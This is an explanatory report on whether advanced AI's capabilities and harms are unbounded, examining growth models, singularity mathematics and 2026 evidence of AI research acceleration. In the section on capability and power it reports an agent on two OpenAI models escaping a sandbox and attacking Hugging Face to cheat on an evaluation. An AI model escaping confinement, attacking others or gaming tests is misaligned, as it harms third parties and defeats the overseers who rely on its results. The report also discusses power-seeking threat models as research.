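# Infinite power and infinite risk: are advanced AI's capabilities and possible harms unbounded?

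## What the claim says, and what "infinite" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs mental tasks such as writing, programming, planning and proving theorems. Many of those who build it, invest in it or warn against it expect it to lead to superintelligence: AI that far exceeds people, including large groups of experts, at nearly all intellectual tasks. They often describe what would follow as if it had no limits. In hopeful accounts, advanced AI cures any disease and makes almost any good nearly free, while in fearful ones it can do any amount of damage, up to human extinction. Whether its power has limits depends partly on growth, physics and economics, and partly on what is meant by "infinite", "unlimited" and "absolute", which each have several meanings that speakers seldom choose between.

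Only one well-known statement of the claim comes close to a literal infinity. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) proposes to put intelligence and energy into a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". Much of the manifesto is about economic growth. He says AI that assists workers leads in turn to higher productivity, higher wages, more demand and more supply, with "no upper bound". He writes that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because developed countries are losing population and natural resources have "sharp limits", he concludes that only technology can drive growth forever. He thinks scarce resources won't stop it because technology keeps getting more out of less, until people can "do everything with nothing", a phrase he quotes from the designer Buckminster Fuller.

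The argument depends heavily on that last step, because if resources are finite, output can grow past every level only if output per unit of resource does too. Andreessen's targets are more modest than his slogan. He wants energy use to rise to a thousand times the level of today's rich countries, and he thinks the world could hold 50 billion people "or more". He also writes "we are not Utopians". The only thing he calls infinite outright is human wants, an observation he credits to the economist Milton Friedman. He infers from it that demand is infinite and that job growth can continue forever.

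Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that "we are close to creating a genie that can grant any wish", according to NDTV Profit's *A Genie That Can Grant Any Wish*. He was speaking to Ti Morse (2026) in *Sam Altman*, an episode of Morse's podcast Relentless dated 25 July. The remark reads best as a slogan. Taken literally, it means the genie could grant even wishes that contradict each other, but Altman went on to call the space of possible wishes "incredibly big", which is how people talk about large finite things. He also brought up the genie while discussing the marketing problems of OpenAI and the wider industry, according to *Sam Altman’dan yapay zeka otoriterliği uyarısı*, Ekonomist's Turkish report on the interview.

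He also said in the interview that "we are now, like, in the singularity". In mathematics, a singularity can be a point at which a quantity grows past every finite value. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) uses the word for the threshold at which AI surpasses humans, which AI could cross without any quantity becoming infinite. Altman had argued a year earlier that the change would be gradual, with each new capability soon becoming routine, and that doesn't require an infinite quantity either.

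Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is more careful. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". He has in mind an AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies would be crudely equivalent to 10 to 100 million experts who never sleep, which is hard to picture but finite. He adds that the response time of the physical world may limit the system and, like critics of godlike language, warns against thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way.

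The oldest of these phrases, "something approaching absolute power", is also the hardest to interpret. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a layman's introduction from 2016, reports that Shane Legg, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, expected superintelligent AI to be this powerful, citing only unspecified "interviews". Legg's technical work suggests that the phrase should not be read literally. His doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (Legg, 2008), studies theoretical agents whose performance is a provable upper bound on what any general-purpose computable agent can achieve, and asks what limits real agents meet when they try to approximate them. The ordinary political sense of "absolute" fits better. Nobody can check an absolute monarch, even if he rules a small, poor country. In an online exchange, Legg said he wanted to maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI (artificial general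 intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's), because it is likely to be the one that matters. This worry is about a system without rivals, which could still have finite power.

Warnings about harm tend to be similarly definite. The FAQ collects several, including the physicist Stephen Hawking's view that superintelligence "could spell the end of the human race" and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's reference to "species-ending problems". Human extinction would be about as bad as anything people can name, but neither man called the harm infinite.

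### Four readings of one word

The same loose vocabulary can therefore express at least four different claims.

| Reading | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Larger than every finite number; describes a single quantity or outcome | The number of fractions between 0 and 1 |
| Unbounded | Able to pass any finite level you name, though every value reached may be finite | A savings balance that earns compound interest forever |
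| Astronomically large | Finite, but so large that everyday comparisons fail | The number of ways to order a pack of 52 cards |
| Unknown bound | A limit exists, but nobody can state its height | The top speed that any human sprinter could ever reach |

The pack of cards shows that a finite number can be far larger than intuition suggests. It has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders. If eight billion people had each shuffled a pack every second since the Big Bang, they would have produced fewer than 10²⁸ of them. The sprinter shows that a limit can exist without anyone being able to say exactly where it lies. Nobody will ever run 100 metres in one second, but a new record shows only that the limit on speed is at least that high.

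Much of the serious writing about superintelligence describes rapid improvement that eventually reaches a limit. The FAQ that quotes Legg on absolute power also describes an AI that rewrites itself to become smarter, then uses that gain to find the next improvement sooner. In its worked example, a machine that starts the year making one breakthrough every nine days, and gains 10% in speed each time, makes one every second by the end of March. In the FAQ's account, the cycle ends at "some physical limit", a technical obstacle that no intelligence can find a way around. The FAQ therefore does not claim that an AI's capabilities are unbounded, though a reader who overlooks this limit will think it does.

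A quantity can grow forever and still have an upper bound. For example, a quantity that starts at 1/2 and each year covers half of the remaining distance to 1 goes 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on. It rises every year but never passes 1. Andreessen writes that the upward spiral should continue forever, and elsewhere that growth has no upper bound. These are separate claims, and evidence for endless improvement would support only the first, which is weaker.

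The two terms people most often confuse are "infinite" and "unbounded". The counting numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on are unbounded because there is always a larger one, but each of them is finite. A scale can also be bounded and still include an infinite value, if that value is at the top with nothing above it. Daniel Lehmann makes this point in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* about utility, the number decision theorists use to represent how good an outcome is to the person choosing.

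His example is a patient who can do nothing and die within weeks, or have an operation that leads either to a long and happy life or to immediate death. Suppose death on the table has utility 0, a few more weeks have utility 1, and the long life has utility 1,000. If μ is the chance that the operation succeeds, its average value is μ × 1,000, which equals 1 when μ is one in a thousand. Below that chance the patient should stay at home. In the standard theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern there is always some such break-even point, because all utilities are finite. Lehmann thinks a patient who would take the operation at any chance above zero, however small, is not being irrational. His theory represents this patient by giving the long life an infinite utility. Then μ times that utility is still infinite for every positive μ, and no break-even point exists. (Pascal's wager, the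 17th-century argument for religious belief, has the same structure.)

The economist Robert Aumann argued that utilities should be bounded. If they were not, then for any tiny probability, such as one in a million, some prize would be so good that a person should give up a guaranteed long and happy life for that chance of winning it, even though losing would mean death. With the numbers above, any prize worth more than a billion would be enough. Aumann found that absurd. Lehmann replies that the argument counts against unbounded utilities but not against infinite ones. If the long life is already infinitely good and nothing is better, no such prize exists.

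The two patterns appear in different claims about AI. If a machine's abilities kept doubling, they would follow the counting-number pattern, with no ceiling but a finite level at every date. Someone who holds that human extinction is infinitely bad is instead putting a single infinite value at the bottom of a scale. That judgement doesn't require an infinitely powerful machine, since killing a finite number of people takes a finite amount of power. Either "infinite power" or "infinite risk" could therefore be true while the other was false.

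### Capability, power, severity and risk

Capability is what an AI system can do on tasks set to it. Power is the ability to change the world, and it needs resources, access and time as well as capability. For example, in July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in order to cheat on an internal evaluation. Leaving the sandbox gave the models more access but did not make them more capable. OpenAI could still shut them down, which limited their power however well they could write code.

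Some definitions of intelligence blur this line. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) cite a survey of the cognitive sciences by Legg and Marcus Hutter, who found that definitions of intelligence converge on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition is reasonable, but anyone who uses it to conclude that greater intelligence brings greater power may have proved less than it seems, because the definition already contains part of the conclusion. The substantive question is how much a system can achieve in its actual environment, with the money, machines and permissions it has.

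The severity of a harm is how bad it would be if it happened, and its risk combines severity with probability, most simply by multiplying them. A hazard that would kill a million people but has a one in ten million chance of occurring in a given year has an expected toll of 0.1 deaths per year. A dangerous road junction with an even chance of killing ten people in a year has an expected toll of five. The first hazard is a hundred thousand times more severe, but by this measure its risk is fifty times smaller. Many people would give the large disaster extra weight because a society may never recover from it. That is defensible, but judging the risk still requires estimating how likely the disaster is, and its enormous severity is a reason to do so.

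The choice among the four readings matters when calculating expected harm, which is severity multiplied by probability. If the severity is infinite, the expected harm is infinite at any probability above zero, whether one in two or one in a trillion. If the severity is astronomically large but finite, halving the probability halves the expected harm. A speaker who says "infinite" for emphasis and a listener who takes it as arithmetic will therefore reach very different views about how much a small reduction in danger is worth.

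### The argument in numbered form

Behind the slogans there is an argument, and it is easier to examine when its parts stand separately.

1. AI capability can grow without limit.
2. Capability turns into power over the world.
3. Power can serve good or bad ends alike.
4. So the possible benefit and the possible harm of AI are both without limit.

The most charitable reading of "without limit" is "unbounded", since few people think a machine will ever have an infinite amount of anything. On that reading, the argument has a gap at premise 2, because power can rise with every gain in capability and still stay below a fixed limit. Suppose capability is C and power is C/(1 + C). Power is 0.5 at C = 1, 0.9 at C = 9 and 0.99 at C = 99. It keeps rising as C grows without bound, but it never reaches 1. For the conclusion to follow, premise 2 would have to be that power eventually exceeds any given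 level as capability grows, which is a much stronger claim about the world.

Even if that holds, the conclusion concerns only what is possible. Step 4 is about severity and includes no probabilities, so "infinite risk" does not follow without a further argument about how likely the worst outcomes are. Step 4 also does not imply that any single outcome is infinitely good or bad.

Academic arguments for taking AI danger seriously rely on weaker claims. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review two of them. One, which they call the Problem of Power-Seeking, holds that under certain assumptions advanced AI systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways as they pursue their goals. It concludes that there is a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require capability or harm to be unlimited. Refuting the four-step argument would therefore not refute this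 one.

Premise 1 is appealing largely because of the intelligence explosion, the mathematician I. J. Good's idea that AI would improve AI at an accelerating rate. This report tests premise 1, premise 2 and the size of the possible harm separately below. Premise 3 depends more on concepts than on measurement.

### Power for good and bad ends

If AI is a tool, premise 3 means that the knowledge it supplies is not divided into helpful and harmful kinds. Andreessen's manifesto contains an example, though he uses it to argue for nuclear energy. He quotes Thomas Murray, a US atomic energy commissioner, who said in 1953 that the splitting atom, used for years in weapons, could now be used for constructive work. Both uses relied on the same physics. Michael Nielsen (2024), a researcher at the Astera Institute, treats this as a general and recurring problem, because a deeper understanding of the world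 leads to technologies that give people ever more power both to improve the world and to damage it. He finds the problem in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and geoengineering as well as in AI.

If AI pursues goals of its own, the premise rests on the orthogonality thesis, roughly the idea that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. There are exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception is a reason to think that a highly capable system must be kind.

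Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be dangerous even if the idea of a rogue AI is far-fetched. For him, the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. Both would exist even if every machine did exactly what its user asked. He concludes that much of the work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend, is well meant but speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities. Ekonomist reports a related fear from Altman, who is less worried that AI will grow too strong by itself than that a single company will end up controlling it.

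The main qualification to premise 3 is that power can serve both ends without serving them "alike", because it may serve one better than the other. Burning down a house takes one person an hour, while building one takes a crew several months. Starting an epidemic requires releasing a pathogen in one place, whereas a vaccine has to go through trials and manufacturing and then reach billions of people. In other fields the balance is less clear. Someone attacking a computer system needs to find only one flaw, and the defender would like to find them all, but the defender has the source code and can search it with the same AI before the software is released.

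This affects the conclusion of the four-step argument. Suppose that as capability C grows, the damage an attacker could attempt grows in proportion to C, and the damage a defender could prevent grows in proportion to C². Both are unbounded, but past a certain point the defender can prevent all the damage the attacker attempts. If the exponents are swapped, the unprevented damage grows without limit. Premise 3 is true in both cases, so the conclusion depends on the relative speed of attack and defence, which probably differs from one technology to the next.

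A defence may also be no use if it arrives late. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the challenges from rapid AI progress, but that others will come before it exists. For example, moderately capable AI might be enough to develop a dangerous weapon, while countering that weapon might require a much more capable system.

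Andreessen takes the opposite view, that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology creates. His examples are the Green Revolution for starvation, vaccines for pandemics, and indoor heating for cold. These successes count against the assumption that destruction always wins. But in every case enough people survived to keep working on the problem, for generations if necessary. Human extinction would leave nobody to do that, so past successes are better evidence about recoverable harms than about extinction, the harm that matters most to those who fear AI.

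## Can AI capability grow without bound?

The best-known argument for runaway growth in AI comes from a 1965 essay by I. J. Good. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

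Taken strictly, Good's argument covers only one step, from the first such machine to its successor, while an explosion takes many. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good left it implicit that the first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. How far the chain goes depends on how much each machine adds and how long it takes to build. Good's argument is compatible with both bounded and unbounded growth. If every gain is half the size of the previous one, the total never exceeds twice the first gain, even after infinitely many rounds, but if every gain is the same size, the total eventually passes any level.

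### The exponent r

Economists and AI forecasters often model this feedback with the equation dA/dt = kAʳ. Here A is some measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k sets the scale. The exponent r measures how strongly better AI speeds up further progress. Doubling A doubles the speed when r is 1, more than doubles it when r is above 1, and increases it but less than doubles it when r is between 0 and 1.

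In the table, A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year, so capability initially rises at 10% a year in every row.

| r | Growth | A after 5 years | After 9 years | After 20 years | A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 1.50 | 1.90 | 3.00 | Never |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 1.56 | 2.10 | 4.00 | Never |
| 1 | Exponential | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.39 | Never |
| 1.1 | Hyperbolic | 1.67 | 2.57 | 9.31 | In year 100 |
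| 2 | Hyperbolic | 2.00 | 10.00 | No value | In year 10 |

For any r above 1, the curve climbs towards a vertical line at a definite date, the mathematical singularity.

Capability is still unbounded in the rows marked "never". With r at 0.5, it eventually passes any level you name. The same is true when r is negative and every gain makes the next one slower, although with r at −1, A takes about five million years to reach 1,000. The value of r affects only how soon capability reaches each level, and no value produces a ceiling. Ord attributes this to the simple form of the equation, since slightly more flexible equations level off easily. A forecaster who uses this equation has therefore assumed that capability is unbounded and cannot use the model as evidence for it.

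### Solomonoff's four years

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a simple route to a singularity in 1985. Computing speeds had been doubling at a regular pace, a version of Moore's law. In this scenario, AIs take over the research that keeps the trend going, and they run on the computers they improve. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, because each term covers half the remaining distance to 4. After four years, computing speed in this model has doubled infinitely many times and is infinite.

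The arithmetic is correct, so any fault must lie in the assumptions. The tenth doubling takes about 34 hours and the twentieth about two minutes. In those two minutes the AI researchers would have to design a faster chip, manufacture it, install it and move themselves onto it.

The *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a self-improving machine with the same structure. Its first breakthrough takes nine days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many breakthroughs would take 90 days in total if no physical limit intervened.

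The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speeds don't have to double each time to produce a singularity. The nth generation of machines only has to be n² times as fast as the first. The generations then take 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which adds up to about 1.64 times the length of the first. But if the nth generation is only n times as fast, the times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These also shrink towards zero, but their sum eventually passes every finite number, although slowly (it takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10), so there is no singularity. Progress may therefore keep getting faster without ever becoming infinitely fast.

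### Faster than exponential, but finite at every date

With dA/dt = kAʳ, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity, where A becomes infinite in finite time. Many recent models use this form, and Ord shows that the modelers have confused faster-than-exponential growth with growth that reaches a singularity. His counterexample is dA/dt = A log A. Starting from A = 10, this gives about 523 after one unit of time, 24 million after two, and a number with 149 digits after five. A eventually exceeds any exponential curve, but it is finite at every date.

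Whether A reaches infinity at a finite date depends on the total time its doublings take. In exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long, so infinitely many take forever. With r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example, and the total is finite. With A log A, the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n as long as the first, as in Moravec's slow series, and the total has no limit. Ord's general test is that a singularity at a finite date requires the integral of 1/f(A), from the starting level up to infinity, to be finite, where f(A) is the speed of progress at level A.

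A log A could arise in practice if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity were proportional to the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another's work. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, preferred this equation because he found it hard to see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". Ord concedes that in continuous models only a narrow family of equations behaves this way, and that a slight increase in the difficulty of research would push growth out of that family. He thinks the possibility would matter little if improvement really were continuous.

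### Generation time

AI improves in discrete cycles. A laboratory designs a model, trains it, tests it and uses it to help develop the next one. Ord calls the time one cycle takes the generation time, by analogy with populations and nuclear chain reactions. This time depends on what is being improved. An AI can rewrite the software around it, such as its prompts and tools, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, takes months. Replacing the lithography machines that print advanced chips could take decades.

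Suppose each round of improvement adds A² to an AI's capability, A, a rule that would produce a singularity in a continuous model. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and, after six rounds, about 10 trillion. If each round takes six months, this growth takes three years. Capability is still finite at that point and after every later round, because a finite number of finite gains, however large, has a finite sum. It could become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many rounds took place before then.

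Ord proves that a singularity then occurs exactly when two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink quickly enough for their infinite sum to be finite, which he calls the Zeno condition, and the gains must have an infinite sum. Exceeding one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. In one of his examples, every round multiplies A by 2 to the power A, but the generation time falls only as 1/n, so there is no singularity. In another, the nth round adds only 1/n to A, but the generation time falls as 1/n^1.01, so there is one. If the first round in this second example lasted a year, infinitely many rounds would take about 101 years. After a million rounds, A would have risen by only about 14.

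No singularity can occur if generation time has a minimum, however short, and Ord thinks it very likely does. The loops that take seconds cover only a small part of what makes AI better, and he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Longer loops involve training runs, experiments and manufacturing, each of which probably needs some minimum time.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds a similar limit using a different model. It defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. This number is the boost that an improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, an improvement leads to larger ones in later cycles, and below 1 its effect dies away. Extra computing power and staff can speed this up only so far, because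 an improvement has to reach the next model before it can help build another. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an improvement can double at most once every six months.

A floor on generation time still allows unbounded growth, which is all that premise 1 requires. If the floor were one week and capability doubled every week, capability would grow about 4.5 quadrillion-fold in a year and could keep growing at that rate. Ord's theorem therefore rules out infinite capability on a particular date, but not growth without bound, which is the version of the claim that most people have in mind. Ruling out that version would require a ceiling on capability itself.

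### How an explosion could end

Ord expects a ceiling too, and he describes how growth might approach it. At first, human researchers set the pace and capability grows exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, the time needed to develop each generation of AI falls towards machine timescales, and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once that time can fall no further, growth is exponential again, though much faster than before. Finally, the remaining improvements become scarce and capability levels off.

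The last two phases together follow the logistic equation, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. When A is 1% of K, the subtracted term slows growth by only 1%. At half of K it slows growth by half, and at K growth stops. An exponential fitted to the early years would match them closely but miss the later slowdown and the ceiling.

Growth could stop below the highest intelligence possible in principle, at the best that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data allow. It could stop even earlier because of some weakness in the AI that began the process, so two intelligence explosions could end at different levels. Burtsev similarly finds that self-amplification can be strong but temporary, although a major scientific advance could let it go further. These limits do not imply that the ceiling is low or safe. Ord points out that even a tenfold speedup in progress from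 AI, with no change in the shape of the curve, would deliver a decade's worth of advances every year.

### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

One well-known extrapolation to infinity has recently come due. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. In terms of the earlier equation, r is almost exactly 2. The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026, and the predicted population becomes infinite. The actual world population on that day was about 8.3 billion.

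| Mid-year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

The formula did well for some time after its publication. In 1975 the real population was more than 10% above its prediction, so anyone checking only the population would have thought the forecast too cautious. The error showed up earlier in the growth rate. By 1990 the formula required growth of 2.7% a year, while the actual rate was below 2% and falling. The formula predicts a population of 179 billion one year before the singularity.

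In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad uses this case to warn against assuming that accelerating growth will continue. He cites a United Nations projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The case also illustrates Ord's theorem. A human generation lasts about 25 years and cannot shrink towards zero, so no number of children per family could have produced an infinite population by 2026, however well the curve fitted.

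But we can't infer much from the comparison about where growth in AI capability would slow. Population growth slowed largely because people chose to have fewer children, and AI research has no obvious equivalent. The time between AI generations is already short and may still be falling.

### Thorstad's and Chollet's doubts

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts the growth that is supposed to follow. In the model he attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such claims need many excellent reasons, and that showing that this growth is physically possible is nowhere near enough.

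Thorstad's main empirical objection is that good ideas become harder to find, much as the fish left in a pond are the hardest to catch. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by spending vastly more on research, whose productivity fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad argues that using AI researchers won't solve this, because the problems themselves get harder, no matter who works on them.

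He is right about the difficulty, but AI progress could also increase the number of researchers. Ord describes a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues that includes both effects. It starts from a standard equation in growth economics, dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), in which L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, while β is above zero and represents ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, progress is slower than exponential. But if A is the efficiency of AI systems that can do research as well as people, doubling A allows the same computers to run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Substituting this into the equation makes dA/dt proportional to A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β.

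Thorstad's chip example can be put into this equation. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 improved chips roughly three-million-fold, and keeping up that pace took about eighteen times the research effort. These figures make β about a fifth of λ, so if λ is 1, r is about 1.8. Ideas did get harder to find, but far more slowly than chips improved, so a research workforce that had grown in step with the chips would have more than made up for the added difficulty. This rough calculation covers only hardware, assumes that AI labour can replace every input, including factories, and does not give the value of r for AI research. It does show that explosive growth is possible while research productivity falls, provided that research labour grows fast enough to compensate.

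Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can be made arbitrarily fast but the last tenth cannot be sped up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. This limit lasts as long as the last tenth stays as slow as it is.

François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library for neural networks, argues in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that intelligence is always part of a larger system of bodies, tools, culture and institutions, so improving the brain alone achieves little. He adds that self-improving systems are already common, since better robots can build better robots and wealth can be invested to create more wealth. In his view, such systems run into bottlenecks and counter-reactions, and tend to grow linearly or level off. His main example is science, which he thinks has progressed roughly linearly despite the tools it has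 produced for itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answers Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He observes that chimpanzees also depend on their environment, yet humans became far more capable than chimpanzees. He cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and surpassed the whole human tradition of play in three days. He disputes the claim that real systems never sustain exponential growth by pointing to the world economy, which has done so because people find ways around bottlenecks. He accepts that waiting for experiments would still cause some delay, and suggests that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, progress might be only fifty times faster.

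The reply is right that Chollet hasn't shown an intelligence explosion to be impossible. His examples show that feedback often fizzles out, not that it must. But AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence for an explosion than it looks, because Go has fixed rules and an automatic score. Ord notes that much recent AI progress has relied on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that performance may level off on tasks without such a check.

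The two men are closer on premise 1 than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky agrees that the speed of light and the supply of matter and usable energy would eventually stop the growth of even the smartest mind. He objects to inferring "harmless" from "bounded", which he compares to saying that a supernova is only finitely hot.

### Measures that can reach infinity harmlessly

"Infinite capability" can be a product of the units used to measure it. Engineers often rate a system by its mean time between failures. A system that gets 99% of tasks right fails on average once in 100 tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right fails once in 1,000. If reliability reaches 100%, the mean time between failures is infinite. This doesn't require anything impossible, and the system may still be useless at any other kind of task. Ord compares this to the singularity at the edge of the black hole in Karl Schwarzschild's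 1916 description. Physicists took decades to establish that the singularity came from the choice of coordinates.

One of the most widely used measures of AI progress has a similar property. The nonprofit evaluator METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a person would need. Ord points out that an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, however long. A model could achieve that and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

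Units also affect whether progress seems to be speeding up. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Switching to or from a logarithmic scale can make ordinary acceleration appear or disappear, but it cannot hide a true singularity, because if a quantity grows past every level, so does its logarithm.

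### Evidence of acceleration in 2026

The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from an eleven-week study by METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal data, unreleased models and staff. The researchers found that scores on the company's main capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's overall estimate is that the pace on well-specified tasks has doubled, though it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

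METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI but considers this figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People still direct the research, and AI mainly assists them. This fits Chollet's picture of progress by a whole system of people and tools, but the feedback in that system is also getting stronger, which he did not expect. The acceleration was also greater than some specialists expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

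In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure, estimating that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, partly because individual productivity is different from the company's overall pace. Thorstad's bottleneck arithmetic shows how both figures could be true. If AI made 55% of the work twelve times faster and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would go about twice as fast.

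The result warrants caution. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it could help other developers. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but Infobae reports that METR's researchers changed their minds several times and have no confidence in the conclusion. Even a well-founded twelve-month outlook would not justify predicting endless growth.

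OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures how badly they predict text they have not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI's plot of these losses shows the decline accelerating steeply in 2026.

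This acceleration is weaker evidence of self-improvement than Anthropic's, because OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. But the company thinks AI could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. The curve is also in doubt, partly because OpenAI's test data are limited. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports Ord's concern that the curve's shape is a product of the measurement, which thezvi thinks is possible but unlikely. The loss also doesn't capture the effects of anything done after pretraining, including the training that produced reasoning models.

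Loss is an example of a quantity with an unknown bound. It cannot fall to zero, since no model could predict every line of code with certainty, but OpenAI does not know where the floor is. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 covered 29% of the available distance if the floor is 0.2, and 59% if it is 0.6. Reaching the floor would not mark the limit of intelligence either. OpenAI expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in ability as the floor gets closer, and reasoning step by step makes models far more capable without lowering their loss.

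Broader measures also mostly show acceleration, though it began earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the speedup starting in April 2024. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the one measure of four that showed no acceleration came from a test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that a shared measurement flaw could explain why separate indexes sped up at about the same time. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on work inside OpenAI, where the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026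 than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted.

AI progress has probably accelerated, and at Anthropic the main reason is probably AI itself. It is less clear how well this carries over from tidy test problems to ordinary research. Burtsev adds that fast growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification, since more money and computing power can also produce it.

### Why no finite record can show unbounded growth

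Even perfect measurements would not settle premise 1. In the table of growth rates above, the curves for r = 1 and r = 1.1 differ by little more than 1% after five years, yet only the r = 1.1 curve ever becomes infinite, in year 100. METR's confidence interval for the acceleration at Anthropic, 1.5 to 2.8, is far too wide to distinguish curves this close.

Better instruments would not show whether AI capability can grow without limit, because that depends on how AI behaves at levels nobody has yet observed. Any record of capability up to today fits both a curve that flattens next year and one that rises forever. Ord makes the same point about singularities. Measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor exclude an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, because slow progress can later speed up and fast progress can fade.

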